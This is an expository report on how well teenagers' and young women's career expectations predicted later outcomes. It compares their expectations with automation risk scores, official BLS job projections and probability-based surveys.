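Census figures for the whole workforce also imply a modest shift. Executives, professionals and technicians made up a quarter of workers in 1980 and a third in 1990, according to Deseret News' *1 in 3 workers at start of 90s was white collar*. Those rounded fractions imply a rise of about 8 percentage points, but the true rise was probably smaller. None of the comparable groups in Carroll and colleagues' list grew by more than 22%, and growth at that rate would raise a quarter of the workforce to only about 30%.

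The labor shift these boys are known for facing was real but slow, and half of them had expected to work in occupations that gained from it. A boy who wrote "lawyer" in 1980 had picked a growing occupation, but far more boys wanted to be lawyers than there were places for them.

### Deaths among men who had expected declining occupations

Muller and colleagues collected these figures to study early death. Their main finding is about the harm that unmet expectations might cause, not how accurate expectations are.

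By 2015 about 60 of the men had died by suicide and about 40 by drug poisoning. Men who had expected to work in an occupation that later declined died by suicide at 2.91 times the rate of men who had expected professional work (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 7.88), and by drug poisoning at 2.62 times the rate (1.15 to 5.94). The researchers controlled for test scores, family background, education and depressive thoughts in high school. With so few deaths, the estimates are very imprecise, and the true ratios could be only a little above 1. Expectations had no clear link to deaths from heart disease or cancer.

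The men's actual jobs in early adulthood did not account for the difference, since the ratios were still 2.73 and 2.76 after the researchers added those jobs to the model. Muller and colleagues suggest that the men suffered because a line of work they had built their identity around was disappearing, but they did not test whether the men who died were the ones who had failed to get the job they expected. Carroll and colleagues say there were too few deaths to test this.

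The decline of an occupation is also hard to separate from the kind of work it involved. Men who had expected growing jobs that needed no degree also had an estimated suicide rate 1.51 times that of men who had expected professional jobs, with an interval from 0.51 to 4.43 that overlaps heavily with the one for declining jobs. A study cited by Carroll and colleagues adds some doubt, since it found fewer deaths from suicide and substance abuse in places more vulnerable to the loss of blue-collar work.

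### Young women who planned to stay at home

Young women in the late 1960s were about to see a larger change than the boys of 1980, and they misjudged it in the opposite way, by expecting too little. The National Longitudinal Survey of Young Women began in 1968 with interviews of women aged 14 to 24. Shaw and Shapiro studied the oldest, who were 22 to 24 at the first interview, and so no longer adolescents, and 34 to 36 in 1980. Their sample includes only white women because, in a preliminary analysis, Black women's plans were only weakly linked to their later work. Shaw and Shapiro couldn't tell whether Black women had met more obstacles or had understood the question differently.

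Interviewers repeated the question in most years, so we can see how the large error in the women's 1968 plans shrank. The table divides the women by whether they had more than twelve years of schooling.

| Year of interview | Planned to work at 35: all | Twelve years or less | Thirteen years or more | Share error, all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 33% | 31% | 37% | 0.31 |
| 1969 | 42% | 39% | 46% | 0.22 |
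| 1970 | 45% | 41% | 52% | 0.19 |
| 1971 | 47% | 43% | 54% | 0.17 |
| 1972 | 54% | 47% | 66% | 0.10 |
| 1973 | 55% | 50% | 65% | 0.09 |
| 1975 | 57% | 49% | 69% | 0.07 |
| 1977 | 64% | 60% | 69% | 0.00 |
| 1978 | 68% | 64% | 75% | 0.04 |
| In the labor force, 1980 | 64% | 58% | 74% | |

Some of the jump between 1968 and 1969 in the share of women planning to work probably comes from a change in the question. Starting in 1969, interviewers asked about "your future job plans" instead of "your future plans", and about the kind of work a woman would like to be doing at 35. Keeping house was still an acceptable answer, but the new wording steered women toward naming a job. Shaw and Shapiro accept that the change may have mattered but point out that the share kept rising afterward. It rose by 26 percentage points from 1969 to 1978, while the wording stayed the same.

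The survey also made women choose between work and family, so a woman who planned to do both could answer that she would be raising a family and not be asked whether she would also have a job. Kuziemko, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *The Mommy Effect*, suspect that the survey therefore overstated how many women expected to be full-time homemakers. They compared it with three polls from 1961 and 1962 that offered a list of occupations or let respondents answer freely. In those polls, between 55% and 60% of girls in their last year of high school expected to be homemakers, compared with about two-thirds of 18-year-olds in the 1968 survey. The wording seems to explain a small part of the gap between plans and outcomes.

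Shaw and Shapiro describe the women's expectations as adaptive, meaning that the women revised them as circumstances changed instead of anticipating the change. Women who had been to college revised theirs fastest. In 1968 their expectations were 37 percentage points too low, compared with 27 points for women without college, because far more of the college group would end up working. By 1972 the college group's expectations were within 8 points of the outcome, while those of women without college were still 11 points too low.

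The women's expectations of working at 35 did not add up to the right total until 1977, when they were between 31 and 33. A woman of 32 who says she will be working at 35 often already has the job, so her answer partly describes her present life. A forecaster planning child care or college places in 1968 would have needed the right total when the women were in their early twenties, and at that age their expectations were off by almost half the eventual total.

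The forecast of no change from 1968 was more accurate than the women's plans, which were close to the rate for their mothers' generation at the same age. Claudia Goldin, an economic historian, writes in an article for the Boston Fed that about 30% of the survey's women aged 14 to 21 expected in 1968 to be in the labor force at 35. Most of their mothers were born between 1922 and 1929, and about 30 to 35% of women born in those years had been in the labor force at 35.

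### What the women's plans revealed about individuals

Although the total planning to work rose steadily, many women changed their minds more than once. Just over half gave the same answer, either planning to work or not, in at least six of the first seven interviews. About 12% went from not planning to work to planning to work. The rest, more than a third, gave mixed answers, and just over half of those women showed no clear pattern.

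The more often a woman had said she planned to work, the more likely she was to be in the labor force in 1980. The share in the labor force was 49% among women who had said so once or never, 63% among those who had said so two or three times, 66% among those who had said so four or five times, and 82% among those who had said so every time. After Shaw and Shapiro's controls, women who said so every time were still over 30 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force than women who never did.

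The women's plans were less useful for predicting what any one woman would do. If a forecaster in 1975 had taken the roughly 300 women at the two extremes and predicted that the consistent planners would work and that those with one plan or none would not, about 65% of the predictions would have been right. Predicting that all of them would work would have been right about 64% of the time. The plans added so little because about half of the women with one plan or none were in the labor force anyway.

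Shaw and Shapiro examined why the women's plans failed. Among women who had consistently planned to stay at home, those without a husband, those whose families had little other income and those with more education were more likely to work. They conclude that some women needed the money and that others would have given up too much in wages by staying at home. About one in six of the women who had consistently planned to work was not in the labor force, and most of these had a child under school age. Some had probably left work only for a time. *Working for Pay or Raising a Family*, a dissertation by García-Manglano (2013), followed women from the same survey from age 20 to 54 and found that many moved in and out of paid work, so checking only at 35 misses some of these changes.

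Women who wrongly expected not to work may have earned less as a result. Women who had planned to work in all seven interviews earned almost 30% more an hour in 1980 than women with the same schooling and experience who had never planned to. Planning for the occupation a woman ended up in was associated with nearly twice the wage gain of planning for a different one. Shaw and Shapiro infer that planning ahead helped women get better-paid jobs, although ambition could also explain both the plans and the pay.

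### Later girls overestimated how much they would work

In the 1970s, the next generation of girls corrected the error in these forecasts so quickly that their own forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction.

NBER's *The Quiet Revolution That Transformed Women's Work*, a summary of another paper by Goldin, reports that about 30% of women aged 20 and 21 in 1968 expected to be working at 35. By 1975, 65% of women that age did. The share rose until 1979 and hardly changed during the 1980s. The women in Shaw and Shapiro's study were about 30 in 1975, and only 57% of them planned to work, so the younger women seem to have revised their expectations further than the older ones.

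Kuziemko and colleagues compared girls' expectations with outcomes over six decades. For most years they used Monitoring the Future, an annual survey in which American high school seniors report what kind of work they think they will be doing at 30, with "home-maker" as one of the possible answers. The researchers could not follow those girls individually, so they compared each class with women born in the same years who took part in the government's main employment survey 12 to 20 years later. They tested this method on the 1968 cohort, whose members they could follow, and got nearly the same result as they did by tracking individuals.

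Their figures give rough share errors for a simple division between full-time homemakers and everyone else.

| High school class | Expected to be homemakers | Became homemakers | Share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | 55–60% | somewhat under 40% | about 0.19 |
| 1968 | about two-thirds | about a third | about 0.33 |
| 1978 | about 10% | nearly 20% | about 0.10 |
| Since about 1990 | under 2% | 15–18% | 0.13 or more |

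About a third of girls in the class of 1974 expected to be homemakers, which was still too many, and the class of 1978 expected too few. A class in between must have been about right in total, because expectations were falling fast and happened to pass the correct value. Nothing suggests that its members understood the labor market better than girls a few years older or younger, so judging by the class of 1976 alone would give a badly misleading picture of how accurate teenagers' forecasts were.

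The most recent rows of the table show that a forecast can be poor even when the outcome barely changes. The share of women in their thirties who are homemakers has varied only between 15% and 18% since 1980. A forecast of no change would have been off by at most 3 points, while the girls' expectations were off by at least 13 points, giving a skill below −3.

Kuziemko and colleagues ruled out the possibility that girls made this mistake because they underestimated how many children they would have, since high school girls want more children on average than they go on to have. They also checked whether "homemaker" had become too old-fashioned a word for girls to choose, and found that books used it far more often than "stay-at-home mom" until at least 2008. But girls may have been reluctant to choose it for other reasons, such as the role's low status among their classmates.

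Kuziemko and colleagues cite interviews that two Northwestern University graduates conducted with 43 members of their sorority. The women had left college in the early 1990s, and all had expected demanding careers. Of the 34 who became mothers, eight stayed in full-time jobs, 15 moved to flexible or part-time work and 11 stopped working. Only two of those 11 had planned to stop. These women had gone to a selective university and are not typical of their generation.

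### Forecasting from one's mother

Kuziemko and colleagues explain both errors, expecting too little work and then too much, with a model in which a girl bases her forecast on her mother's experience. Working while raising children takes money, time and effort, and causes guilt. A girl sees the total burden on her mother, µ + δ, and assumes that hers will be the same. Her own burden will actually be µ, because δ was her mother's good or bad luck, but the girl can't separate δ from µ.

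Some of that luck was personal, such as an understanding boss or grandparents who lived nearby. The rest, which Kuziemko and colleagues write as λ, was common to everyone in the mother's generation. Personal luck averages out over thousands of girls, but the common part leads a whole generation to make the same mistake, which surveying more girls cannot correct. If combining work and motherhood has become easier since their mothers' day, λ is positive, and the girls expect combining the two to be harder than it will be and plan to work too little. If it has become harder, λ is negative and they plan to work too much.

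This fits what mothers told pollsters. In the 1950s and 1960s, they said motherhood was easier for them than it had been for their own mothers. From the late 1990s, large majorities said it was harder. Kuziemko and colleagues also found that breastfeeding had become much more common since the 1990s and that mothers spent more hours with their children than their own mothers had. The fit is only modest evidence, because they built the model to produce the pattern it explains and concede that they did not formally test other explanations. Girls in the model also look only at their own mothers, while the real girls of the 1970s changed their minds within a few years, much faster than one generation of mothers replaces another.

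The model implies that girls who expect to repeat their mothers' experience will be right when conditions are stable but wrong when conditions change. Their expectations are therefore unreliable as forecasts when forecasters would most need them.

The answers also became less useful for predicting what individual women would do. In the older cohorts, women who had said in their youth that they planned to work reduced their work less after their first child than other women did. Among women in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, first interviewed in 1979, Kuziemko and colleagues found that such plans predicted the size of this drop poorly, if at all. When nearly every girl plans to work, those plans don't help predict who will keep working.

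García-Manglano compared the same two cohorts and found a similar change in one part of his analysis. Among women born early in the baby boom, those who had expected to stay at home worked less, earned less and held lower-status jobs than those who had expected to work. Among women born later in the boom, those who had expected to stay at home were as likely to have a job as those who had expected to work. But when he pooled the two cohorts and tested the difference between them, he could not confirm it, and he concluded that the change had been gradual.

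### How much of women's move into work was due to technology

Technology was at most one cause of the shift that these women failed to foresee. Kuziemko and colleagues review research that links the rise in women's employment to household appliances and better infant formula, which reduced the time mothers had to spend at home. They also cite Goldin's suggestion that new contraceptives changed how women in the 1960s and 1970s saw themselves. García-Manglano adds feminism, more liberal attitudes and equal opportunity laws. Shaw and Shapiro suggest that well-educated women found better jobs in the 1970s than they had expected. Rytina and Bianchi (1984) found in *Occupational reclassification and changes in distribution by gender* that the biggest change in how men and women were distributed across occupations that decade was the growing number of women among managers.

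The women's error therefore can't be divided between failing to account for technology and failing to account for changes in law or attitudes. The timing gives only a weak clue. Appliances and formula spread over the middle decades of the century, but the share of girls expecting to be homemakers fell from two-thirds to one-tenth in the ten years after 1968. Girls may have been slow to notice what the appliances made possible, or they may have been responding to feminism and the new laws, which arrived at about the time their expectations changed.

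## Teenagers' plans compared with job projections and automation risk scores

Researchers could measure how wrong the 1980 boys and the 1968 women were because they waited to see which jobs existed and who held them. Most headlines about unrealistic teenagers rest on quicker studies, in which researchers survey teenagers once and compare their answers with today's jobs, an official projection of jobs ten years ahead, or a list of automation risk scores. The researchers don't follow up with the teenagers, and they can't yet observe the job mix those teenagers will face at 30.

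### What the one-time surveys found

Psychologist Kevin Hoff and his colleagues studied the career aspirations of 3,367 Americans aged 13 to 18 from 42 states. They used a U.S. Labor Department database of occupations to identify the interests that suit each job, the education it requires and its automation risk. Almost half of the teenagers wanted investigative careers, such as scientific research, or artistic ones. Together, those careers make up 8% of the American labor market, according to the University of Houston (2021). Most of the jobs the teenagers wanted were scored as hard to automate.

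That last result is less reassuring than it seems. There are so few investigative and artistic jobs that most of the teenagers who want one will do something else, which makes the risk score of the job they wanted a poor guide to the risk of the job they will get.

Using PISA data, a 2020 OECD report scored the automation risk of the jobs that 15-year-olds expected to have. Around half of these jobs were at risk in Japan and the Slovak Republic, and fewer in English-speaking and Nordic countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Children's career ambitions are lagging behind the new world of work* (2020). Boys and teenagers from poorer families were more likely to expect a job at risk of automation. The study also found that the jobs teenagers named were nearly identical to those named in 2000, according to Sparks's *Students' 'Dream Jobs' Out of Sync With Emerging Economy* (2020).

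The 2025 report, which covers 690,000 students in 81 countries, similarly found that job expectations have changed little since 2000 and bear little relation to what employers need, according to the summary in CICA's *OECD Release New Report* (2025). Yet expectations of professional work rose over the same years. Both can be true if teenagers chose from the same jobs as before but more of them picked the professional ones.

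Some of the rise in the share of teenagers expecting professional work may come from more of them naming no job. Schleicher writes in *Young people's career expectations aren't meeting labour-market realities* that barely one in four failed to name a job in 2000, and he describes today's uncertainty as a crisis. Among those who did name a job, 47% chose professional work in 2000 and 58% in 2022, according to Teacher magazine's *Preparing teenagers for their future careers*. If a quarter named no job in 2000, that 47% was about 35% of all students. If 39% named no job in 2022, the 58% would also be about 35% of all students. The rise would then reflect only a fall in the share of students naming other kinds of work.

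Teenagers who list the same jobs as earlier teenagers did are not necessarily mistaken, because the labor market may not have changed much in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official US job projections, followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. About half of the country's jobs in 1999 were in occupations that grew or shrank by 10% or less per decade.

According to the OECD, one in five students, and one in three disadvantaged students, expect a job that often requires a degree but do not expect to go to university. This mismatch is between two answers from the same student, so it does not depend on any forecast of the labor market.

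### Why riskier plans become more common with age

Sowa and colleagues matched the jobs that British schoolchildren wanted with Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores. The share who wanted a job at medium or high risk rose with age.

| Age | Wanted a job at medium or high risk |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | 6% |
| 9–11 | 8% |
| 13–14 | 21% |
| 15–16 | 22% |
| 17–18 | 25% |

Each row of the table covers different children. The younger ones drew and wrote down their future jobs in a 2017 survey, and the older ones answered a different survey in England in 2012. The largest jump falls between the two surveys, so some of it could come from the change of survey. Age also explained only about 1% of the variation in risk scores.

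The pattern is still plausible, because many young children want to be athletes, artists or entertainers, which score as hard to automate. Older students more often name common jobs in construction, retail, vehicle repair and manufacturing, which score as easier to automate. Under the same scoring, 48% of American workers in 2013 were in high-risk occupations, nearly twice the share of English 17- and 18-year-olds who wanted a medium- or high-risk job. The rise in risk with age is at least partly the result of teenagers' plans moving closer to the jobs people actually do.

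Parents seem to matter here too. Among the younger children who knew someone in the job they wanted, 47% of those naming a job at higher risk of automation said that person was a parent, compared with 23% of those naming a safer one.

### What a gap between two forecasts can prove

Each of these studies sets one forecast, the teenagers' answers, against another. If the two disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose E is the mix of jobs that teenagers expect, F is the table that researchers compare it with, and A is the mix that eventually comes about. The studies measure D(E, F), but the teenagers' real error is D(E, A). Because the share error works like a distance, the two are linked:

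D(E, A) ≥ D(E, F) − D(F, A)

The teenagers' real error is at least the gap between their plans and the table, minus the table's own error. A large gap can therefore show that their plans are off if the table is reasonably accurate. With jobs split into only two groups, investigative or artistic work and everything else, Hoff's figures give a gap of about 0.4. The table is today's job mix, so its error is that of the persistence baseline, which assumes the mix won't change. For young American men in the 1980s, that error was probably no more than 0.10. If the mix shifts by no more than that again, the teenagers will still be off by at least 0.3. So Hoff and his colleagues could tell, without waiting fifteen years, that too many teenagers want to be scientists and artists. But they measured aspirations, and the same teenagers might have been more realistic about what they expected.

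The argument does not hold for automation risk scores. A risk score is not a share of jobs, and nobody knows in advance how large its error will be. If researchers count a boy's expectation of becoming a truck driver as a mistake because truck driving has a high risk score, their judgment is only as reliable as that score.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The 47% figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019) found problems at nearly every stage of the method used to produce it.

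Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores are based on 70 occupations that they labeled with a group of machine learning experts. The group answered yes or no to whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each occupation's tasks, assuming plenty of data was available, and marked 37 as fully automatable. A model trained on these labels then estimated the probability of automation for all 702 occupations from nine ratings in the Labor Department's database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne called occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk." These occupations employed 47% of American workers.

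The 0.7 cutoff is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland repeated the count with other cutoffs and got 64% of workers at 0.5, 31% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.95.

Some of the original labels are also hard to defend. The group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their listed tasks include interviewing workers and advising management. The instruction to assume that data was available excluded a large part of many jobs, since people are often paid to collect information. Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but their model gave higher risk scores on average to occupations that need more of it.

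Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used an OECD survey in which individual workers report the tasks they do, and got a much lower estimate, with 9% of American jobs at high risk. They argued that people with the same job title do different things, so a machine that could replace one accountant might not replace another. Coelli and Borland doubt that this explains the gap. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides differences between occupations. If an occupation with a score of 0.95 shares a group with one at 0.35, their average is 0.65, which is below the cutoff, so neither counts as high risk.

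Hyee reports that the OECD's version of the worker-level method put 14% of jobs across countries, and 10% in the United States, at a risk above 70%. Frey notes in *Automation and the future of work* that the OECD put another 32% of jobs at a risk between 50% and 70%. With a 50% cutoff, the OECD figure is 46% and Frey and Osborne's is 64%. The two forecasts are much closer than they look at the 70% cutoff, where the figures are 14% and 47%, because many of the OECD's jobs fall just below it.

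### What happened to occupations rated high-risk

The scores estimate only whether jobs could technically be automated, over a period that Frey and Osborne put at perhaps a decade or two. A fair test is therefore whether occupations with higher scores did worse than others, not whether 47% of jobs vanished.

The automation risk scores did slightly worse in the United States. Coelli and Borland compared them with employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in high-risk occupations and about 11% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label, but explained only about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations.

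An older, simpler classification of jobs predicted growth better than the risk scores did. It sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine mental work, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three categories grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the risk scores did not reliably improve the predictions. The scores had predicted growth mainly by identifying the same office and sales jobs, 81% of which were rated high-risk.

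Employment in individual occupations often moved in the opposite direction from what Frey and Osborne's risk scores implied. They rated personal care aides high-risk, but employment in that occupation rose from 1.1 million to over 2 million between 2013 and 2018. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the American think tank ITIF, reports that the number of insurance underwriters, the occupation with the highest risk score, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, the occupation with the lowest, fell by 8.9%. ITIF found a correlation of only 0.26 between the scores and later job losses.

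*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021) compares the OECD's automation risk scores with employment growth in 38 broad occupational groups across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in the half of the groups with higher risk scores and by 18% in the half with lower scores, so the scores correctly identified which half would grow more slowly. But food preparation assistants, the group with the highest risk, had the second-fastest growth of all 38.

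The scores did not predict differences in employment growth between countries. The Slovak Republic had the highest share of jobs at high risk of automation, 35%, and Norway the lowest, 6.5%, but employment grew faster in the Slovak Republic. The OECD suggests that automation may also have raised productivity, lowered prices and increased demand. Slovak teenagers' plans looked very risky in the 2020 report, but the country's high risk score had not so far meant fewer jobs.

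BLS examined employment in occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Ten of them, including truck drivers, translators and fast food workers, had been largely unaffected by earlier computers, so a decline could have pointed to newer robots and AI. Together they grew by 13.9% from 2008 to 2018, twice as fast as all jobs. Seventeen others, such as cashiers and telemarketers, had already been affected by older software and the internet, and they grew by only about 3%. Most of the large job losses BLS found since 1999 were in work such as typing, filing and sewing, which older machines and software had been replacing for decades.

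One reason for the weak link is that jobs change without disappearing. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) attributes most of the change in American work to new tasks within existing occupations. An occupation's initial level of automation was only weakly related to its later change in employment.

Another test used Labor Department surveys that ask workers how automated their job is, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sampson's *Predicting Job Automation* compared the answers for 397 occupations about a decade apart. Frey and Osborne's scores explained about 10% of the variation in the later answers, while assuming no change from the earlier answers explained 46%. The scores also did not predict which occupations had become more automated. Sampson's own earlier model did little better. On average, workers reported slightly less automation the second time. The measure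 is flawed, since workers may stop counting a tool as automation once they are used to it, and a fully automated job has no workers left to survey.

All of these checks rely entirely or mostly on data from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what language models will do to jobs. The pattern of risk may also have reversed. In Switzerland, occupations once rated safe lost the most interest from young people after ChatGPT appeared.

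### Cohort studies that end in a risk score

Studies that follow teenagers for decades have the same problem if their outcome is another risk score. *Whose Job Will Be Taken Over by a Computer?* (Damian et al., 2017) used one of the largest samples in this field, 346,660 students from Project TALENT. It compared the students' social background, intelligence, personality and interests with how likely computers were to take over the jobs they held 11 and 50 years later, as estimated by a risk score. Students with higher intelligence and more interest in the arts and sciences tended to enter jobs with lower scores.

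This shows which teenagers chose the kinds of work that experts later considered safe from automation, but not who lost a job to a computer. A typist in 1971 and a typist in 2010 would get the same score, although most typists' jobs disappeared in between. Anyone still working 50 years later also had a job that computers had not yet replaced. The study starts from personality and interests, so it does not test whether students foresaw what would happen to the jobs they expected to have. Carroll, Duncombe and colleagues came closer to a real test by using census counts to see which occupations had shrunk.

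An Australian study, *The future of work for young people* (2024), has the same limitation. It applies OECD automation risk scores to the jobs that a group of 15-year-olds held over the next ten years. Many started in high-risk jobs and later moved to other work. Those moves could be the ordinary path from a shop or restaurant job to a career, which young people followed long before these scores existed.

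*Automation risks of vocational training programs and early careers in the Netherlands* compares the automation risk of the occupations that students trained for with what they actually did in their first ten years after leaving school. Some went straight into steady work, some continued their education, and others were neither working nor studying. Automation risk had no consistent link to which path they took. On this evidence, students who ignored the scores when choosing a course would not have had a clearly worse start.

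### How well official forecasters did

Judging teenagers' job forecasts fairly requires knowing how well professionals forecast. BLS publishes detailed projections every year or two, based on population, industry trends and research on new technology. When it checked the occupations cited by automation writers, it included the growth it had projected for 2008 to 2018.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
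|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Laborers who move freight and stock | +5% | −1% | +27% |
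| All occupations | +10% | +10% | +7% |

The BLS projections were poor at predicting decline. Of the nine occupations on the full list that lost more than 2% of their jobs, BLS had expected only three to decline, and in each case the actual loss was more than four times the projected one. Assuming that the previous decade's decline would continue would have given much closer forecasts for the first four rows of the table, but very poor ones for loan officers, financial advisors and interpreters. The growth rates are only roughly comparable because the first column comes from a narrower survey than the others.

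A forecast can correctly predict that an occupation will shrink but be wrong about the cause. For example, someone who predicted in 2008 that software would replace telemarketers would have been right that the number of jobs would fall, but BLS attributes most of that fall to caller ID and official "do not call" lists. It also attributes much of the fall in programming jobs to work moving abroad.

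The errors partly cancel when the occupations are added together. BLS projected that the whole group would grow by 7.8%, and it grew by 7.5%. But for the 26 occupations with complete figures, plus one group for all other workers, the projections predicted shares of jobs no better than a forecast that every occupation would keep its 2008 share. The projections' share error is about 0.013, almost exactly the same as that forecast's, and their skill relative to it is about −0.05, which is practically zero.

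The BLS projections did about as well as a forecast of no change, even though this was a hard test. The listed occupations had been singled out as vulnerable, and BLS made the projections around the start of a severe recession. Teenagers' expectations did much worse than a forecast of no change on the comparable measure. The skill of American boys' expectations in 1980 was below −1.5, and that of girls' expectations about homemaking since 1990 was below −3.

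Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, notes that official job growth forecasts have usually got the direction right but have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends. A well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad did worse, because most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later.

Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) describes a paper by the economist Maxim Massenkoff on 80 years of Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts and gives two examples. In 1974, BLS expected large shopping centers to reduce the need for truck drivers because trucks would make fewer deliveries. In 1963, it expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth in jobs for pilots. The second forecast was wrong because supersonic airliners never became widespread, so counting pilots more carefully would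 not have corrected it.

BLS now also sorts occupations into four categories of AI exposure, published alongside its 2025–35 projections and based on estimates of what AI could do and data on how people use it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS describes the effects on jobs as highly uncertain. A researcher could easily compare these categories with a survey of teenagers and report how many expect to work in a highly exposed job, which would repeat the design of the earlier studies with exposure in place of risk.

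### What decline cost the workers who met it

Even when an occupation shrinks, its workers may lose less than the word "risk" suggests. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin and colleagues used the 1986 and 2018 BLS handbooks to identify American occupations that had declined since the mid-1980s. They then studied Swedish workers who had been in the same occupations, using records that cover the whole population.

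Edin and colleagues compared workers who did similar tasks and whose occupations had similar prospects in the 1980s but later did better or worse. This comparison was possible only because the old forecasts had missed some of the decline. Comparing similar workers also helps with a problem in the teenage surveys, where those who choose a declining job may differ in many ways from those who choose a growing one.

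Swedish workers in declining occupations lost about 2% to 5% of their earnings between 1985 and 2013, compared with similar workers in other occupations. Edin and colleagues consider this an upper limit on the average loss. Wages rose over the period for every age, sex and education group they examined, so many of these workers still earned more over time.

For a typical worker in Sweden, being in an occupation that shrank over nearly three decades reduced earnings by less than many one-year pay rises add. Teenagers who have only named such an occupation have not yet spent years training for it, and most will end up in a different one. But a few workers may have lost much more than the average, and other countries might offer workers less help in finding new jobs. The higher suicide rate among American men who had expected to work in declining trades also suggests that the harm goes beyond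 lost earnings.

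## Surveys that ask for probabilities instead of job titles

A survey that lets people name only one job doesn't show how sure they are, and neither does a yes-or-no question. Since the early 1990s, a growing number of economists have instead asked people for the percent chance of each outcome.

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) traces the practice of asking for probabilities to research on shopping by the economist Juster, who asked in 1966 what families mean when they say they intend to buy a car. Juster reasoned that they say yes when the chance is high enough to make yes a better answer than no. He gave families a scale from almost no chance (1 in 100) to practically certain (99 in 100), and their answers predicted their purchases better than a plain yes or no did. Economists mostly ignored the method for the next 25 years because they distrusted people's statements and preferred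 to study their behavior.

Other researchers had asked respondents to choose among phrases such as "very likely" and "not too likely", but people disagree about what the phrases mean. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017), in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, mention evidence that people may take "likely" to mean a higher chance of snow in December than in October. Percentages avoid this problem, and researchers can add them up. If 1,000 students each give themselves a 5% chance of becoming a doctor, their answers imply 50 doctors. If the survey had allowed only one job, all of these students might have named a different one.

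### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose ten students each give a 30% chance of becoming engineers, and two do. Their answers implied three engineers, which was slightly too high. If each had named only their most likely job, perhaps none would have written "engineer", and the forecast would have been zero.

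If ten students each report a 30% chance of becoming an engineer and only two do, the gap could easily be luck. If their chances really were 30% and independent, two or fewer would become engineers about 38% of the time. If 1,000 students said 30% and only 200 became engineers, luck would not be a plausible explanation unless something had affected all of them at once, such as a collapse in engineering hiring.

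Calibration concerns the group. To grade individual answers as well, forecasters use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of people, p is the probability a person stated, and o is 1 if the event happened to that person and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the two students who became engineers each have a squared error of 0.7², or 0.49, and the other eight each have 0.3², or 0.09. The score is (2 × 0.49 + 8 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.17.

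If all ten had said 20%, they would have been perfectly calibrated, but their score would have improved only to 0.16. Suppose instead that the two future engineers had said 70% and the other eight 20%. The average is still 30%, so the group's forecast is as wrong as it was originally, but the score improves to 0.05 because the students had some idea of their own futures.

The persistence baseline works here too. If 20% of an earlier class had become engineers, a forecaster who gave every student a 20% chance would score 0.16. Against that baseline, the students who all said 30% have a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.16, or about −0.06.

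Manski points out another advantage of squaring the errors. If researchers paid respondents less as their squared error grew, those who wanted the highest average payment would do best by stating what they believed. Survey researchers have not done this, partly because they would have to check what happened to each respondent.

### American teenagers who gave percentages in 1997

In 1995 Manski wanted to put questions asking for probabilities into a new U.S. government study, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997. The directors told him that young people could not answer them. The psychologists Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff helped him by having adolescents think aloud while they answered draft questions, then rewriting the questions until the wording was clear. In the final version, interviewers explained a percent chance as a number of chances out of 100. Teenagers practiced by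 estimating their chances of catching the flu and of eating pizza in the next year.

*Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) compared the survey answers of about 3,500 people aged 15 and 16 with what they reported in later interviews.

| Event | Average stated chance | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a regular school a year later | 92.5% | 79.6% |
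| Having a high school diploma by 20 | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| Working over 20 hours a week a year later, if in school | 57.7% | 27.2% |
| Working over 20 hours a week a year later, if not in school | 80.5% | 43.9% |
| Being arrested within a year | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Dying within a year | 18.7% | 0.1% |

The teenagers were nearly right about diplomas and arrests but expected to work about twice as often as they did. The work questions extended only one year ahead and did not cover the kind of job, so they should have been much easier to answer than a question about their occupation at 30.

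The answers about dying are far too high, partly because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know. Answers of 50% pulled the average up to about 20%, while the median was about 10%. Critics used these answers to attack the whole method, and the survey's directors dropped the probability questions for several rounds, then brought them back without the ones about death.

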